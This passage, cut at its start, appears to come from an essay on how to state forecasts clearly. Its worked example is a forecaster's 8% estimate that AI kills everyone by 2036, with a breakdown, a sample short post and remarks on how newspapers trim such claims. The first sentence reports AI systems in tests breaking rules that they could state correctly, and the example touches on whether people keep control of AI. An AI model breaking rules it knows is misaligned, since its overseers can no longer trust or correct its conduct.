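outcome and date. I raised this to 8% in June 2026, after systems in our tests broke rules that they could state correctly.

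Her figures are coherent, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 9% = 8%. A reader who disagrees can also see which figure they dispute. Someone who thinks that people would almost certainly keep control might replace the second 40% with 4%, which lowers the answer to 0.8%, and the two could then argue only about control. If the testers succeed by the end of 2028 and she still says 8% a year later, anyone can ask her why her estimate hasn't changed.

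The statement is far too long for a social media post, but she could link to it from a short one:

> I think there's an 8% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036, and a 92% chance that it doesn't. That's my own judgment, not a calculation from data, and I could easily believe 3% or 20%. My reasons and what would change my mind are in the linked note.

A newspaper would probably print only the opening sentence, and might print only the part before the comma, but its readers would still get the right outcome and year.
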